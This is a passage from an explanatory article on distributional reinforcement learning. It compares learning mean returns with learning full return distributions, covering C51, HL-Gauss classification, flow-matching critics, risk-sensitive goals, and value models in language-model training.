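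*Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to statistics that are not expectations. It shows that adding other statistics to the list never makes a quantile, such as the median, closed. The maximum is closed, but an agent that sees one random next state at a time cannot estimate it without bias. In the second row of the table, the highest possible return is 20 from A and 10 from B, so it is 20 from the start, but averaging these maximums over sampled next states gives 16. Only moments are both closed and possible to estimate without bias. They suit this problem because the Bellman update only adds, scales and mixes, whereas cumulant propagation has to approximate at the ReLU steps inside a neural network.

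Programs that store quantiles, or probabilities as C51 does, therefore have to construct a distribution that matches the stored numbers, update it, and keep only the corresponding numbers from the result. Rowland and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as more numbers are stored. But for 51 stored returns and γ = 0.99, their bound on the average error is 0.99 for statistics that lie between 0 and 1, so it guarantees almost nothing. They report that the learned distributions are nevertheless often accurate.

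### When does learning the distribution change behaviour?

*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) compares a learner that updates means with one that updates distributions, giving both the same experience. It proves that the two learners have the same means after every standard update if each state has its own entry in a table, the learners start with the same means, and the stored returns cover the possible range. Two agents that choose actions by these means will therefore behave identically. The proof uses only the fact that the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means. It also covers some learners that predict with weighted sums of fixed features, even if their "distributions" include negative probabilities.

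In a 12 × 12 grid world, the two learners performed identically, as the theorem requires. Lyle and colleagues then tried two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum. With fixed features, the mean learner learned faster, and it also performed better when there were few of them. With a neural network that learned its own features, the version of C51 generally did better. So the benefit came from how learning distributions affects the way a network trains, and it did not help the simpler agents choose actions.

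In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) found that a network can get this benefit without learning the distribution of returns. They trained values by *classification*. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, takes the usual single-number target, R + γV(S′), and spreads it over neighbouring bins in the shape of a normal curve. With bins of width 1, a target of 4 puts about 50% of the weight on 4, 23% on each of 3 and 5, and 2% on each of 2 and 6. The network learns to predict these weights, and the agent uses only the weighted average of the bins' values.

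The weights describe the training targets. In the second row of the table above, the targets for the starting state are 8 (the mean return from A) and 10, so the network's weights would concentrate around those two values, even though the actual return is 0, 10 or 20.

On Atari, HL-Gauss did better than both squared error and C51. It also raised peak performance by 67% on a simulated robot grasping task and improved results by 40% in the word game Wordle. Using the same output layer with squared error brought no gain, which points to the classification loss as the cause. Farebrother and colleagues found that the advantage mostly disappeared both when Atari ran without its usual random repetition of actions and when the network learned the value of a fixed policy from stored data. This suggests that classification helps a network cope with targets that are noisy or that move as the policy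 improves.

Later work has refined the method. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the ordinary classification loss can bias the mean, and describes a reformulation that recovers the mean. The user also has to choose a range of values for the bins, and *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that too wide a range reduces precision.

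A newer family of value networks uses *flow matching*, in which the network starts from a random number and moves it to a value in several small learned steps. Several of their designers meant them to learn the distribution of returns. Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, tested whether this explained their success. They kept the network the same and changed only its target, which was either a sampled return or the average of several. The two versions learned similar means, but their success rates on four simulated robot tasks sometimes differed:

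| Task | Learning the mean | Learning the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Large humanoid maze | 52% | 30% |
| Giant ant maze | 86% | 74% |
| Moving two cubes | 72% | 72% |
| Medium humanoid maze | 94% | 94% |

Agrawalla and colleagues credit the step-by-step calculation instead, because later steps can correct earlier errors and the network adapts more easily when its targets change. The comparison covered only four tasks, and its agents learned from a fixed set of data. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), flow networks that learn distributions are still largely untested in agents that collect data as they learn.

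### What an average leaves out

All these agents chose actions by mean return, so the experiments are a poor test of how a distribution could help an agent with other goals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two actions can have the same expected return but very different risks.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that loses 1,000, and otherwise earns 100. Its mean return is 98.9, with a standard deviation of about 34.8. The second route's return is normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation. An agent that knows only these two numbers can prove that the chance of losing 1,000 or more is at most 1 in 1,000. That is the actual chance on the first route, but on the second the chance is practically zero. If the robot's owner tolerates a risk of only 1 in 10,000, the agent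 can't show that either route meets the limit, so it has to reject both, although the second is safe. The third moment would distinguish these two routes, but no fixed list of moments is enough to answer every question of this kind.

Learning a distribution does not guarantee that the agent will notice the danger. If it takes the first route 500 times, there is a 61% chance that it never has an accident, in which case it may learn a distribution that doesn't include accidents. Bellemare and colleagues stress that their distributions describe the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not its uncertainty about what the environment is like. An agent facing rare disasters needs to represent both, and it has to base its estimate of the second on something other than a record of its own returns.

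A distribution is also useful if the goal changes after training. In the second row of the earlier table, an agent that has learned the distribution at the start can immediately report a 64% chance of getting at least 10, while one that has learned only the mean, 8.8, would have to learn again. But the 64% applies to an agent that keeps acting as before, and a new goal usually calls for different actions.

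Finding the best actions for the new goal can be harder. Suppose the agent now needs a total of at least 10 points. It should play safe if it already has 10 but may have to gamble if it has none, even when the two situations are otherwise identical. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that step-by-step updating can maximise expected utility exactly only when the utility is linear or exponential. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) handles a wider range of goals by adding a "stock" to the state that tracks the rewards so far.

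A designer who knows the goal before training can again use an indicator. If the state includes the points so far, the reward can be 1 for finishing with at least 10 points and 0 otherwise, and the agent needs only the mean of this reward.

### What a distribution costs

Learning a distribution can take only modest extra computation. C51, for example, trained at about 75% of DQN's speed. A more serious problem is that an agent with limited capacity to represent a distribution may get the mean wrong, even though it uses the mean to choose actions.

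Rowland and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first has a mean reward of 1 and occasionally gives a much larger one. The second has a mean reward of 0.85 and occasionally gives a much smaller one. A learner like C51 that stores only the returns 0, 1 and 2 treats anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 2 as 2. It estimates the first mean as about 0.86 and the second as about 1.01, so it picks the worse action. A learner that stored quantiles made the same mistake, because the quantiles missed the tails. Rowland and colleagues' method learns a set of statistics that includes the exact mean, and it picked the better action. On Atari, it stored only 11 numbers per action, and its mean score was well above that of a program that stored 200 quantile statistics.

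Distributions can also fail to settle while the agent is improving its policy. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0, so an agent that breaks ties inconsistently may switch between them forever. Its estimate of the mean stays at 0, but the distribution it is learning keeps changing. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the means converge quickly in this setting, while the distributions may never converge.

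### Language models

A language model produces an explicit probability distribution over the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so the model formally has a distribution over all the texts it could write.

Researchers can answer very few questions directly from this distribution. For example, the chance that the model will solve a maths problem is the total probability of all texts that end in the right answer. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can add them all up. Instead, researchers have the model write many answers and average the results. *Start Classifying* (2026) estimated the chance that a partly written solution would succeed by having the model finish it 256 times. If the true chance is 50%, this estimate is typically off by about 3 percentage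 points. Sampling also tends to miss rare events, as with the networks that ARC studied.

It is also unclear what the next-token probabilities are beliefs about. A model trained to imitate text should give "yes" a high probability after a question if people would usually write it there, whether or not it is correct. After reinforcement learning, these probabilities act as a policy, and a token's probability is how often the model outputs it. A model could reasonably output its best guess 99% of the time even when that guess is only 60% likely to be correct.

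Some training methods add a separate *value model*, which estimates the expected reward from a partly written answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected reward is the probability that the final answer will be correct. That probability determines the whole distribution of the return, so a value model that learns the mean exactly also provides the distribution.

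Classification still helped in this case. The *Start Classifying* experiments trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on five benchmarks, with 256 attempts at each problem:

| How the value model learned | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Classification, two bins | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| HL-Gauss, 101 bins | 18.7% | 48.1% |
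| No value model (DAPO) | 16.0% | 42.3% |

The value model trained with squared error tended to overrate solutions that were likely to fail. The language model learns from the difference between the result and the value model's estimate, so overestimates make failures count too much and successes too little. On one benchmark, the average difference was −0.60 after a failure and +0.23 after a success. With HL-Gauss, the two averages were about equal in size. HL-Gauss also reduced the squared error of the estimated chances of success by 19%. It therefore estimated the mean more accurately, though these results come from a single family of models with at most 7 billion parameters.

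Many developers have dropped value models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the standard method keeps four models in memory, including a value model that is typically as large as the language model being trained. Simpler methods, such as DAPO, have the language model answer each question several times and compare the rewards for those answers. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that this could limit training on long tasks, where one reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. But it reports that the errors of conventional value models do not fall reliably as the models get larger.

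Other researchers want value models to learn full distributions. *DVPO* (2025) averages several sets of quantile estimates to reduce the effect of noisy feedback, and *DFPO* (2026) argues that a single expected value discards information about randomness that risk-sensitive training could use. Their case is stronger when rewards are graded, because a mean grade of 0.5 could come from answers that are all mediocre or from a mix of excellent and useless ones.
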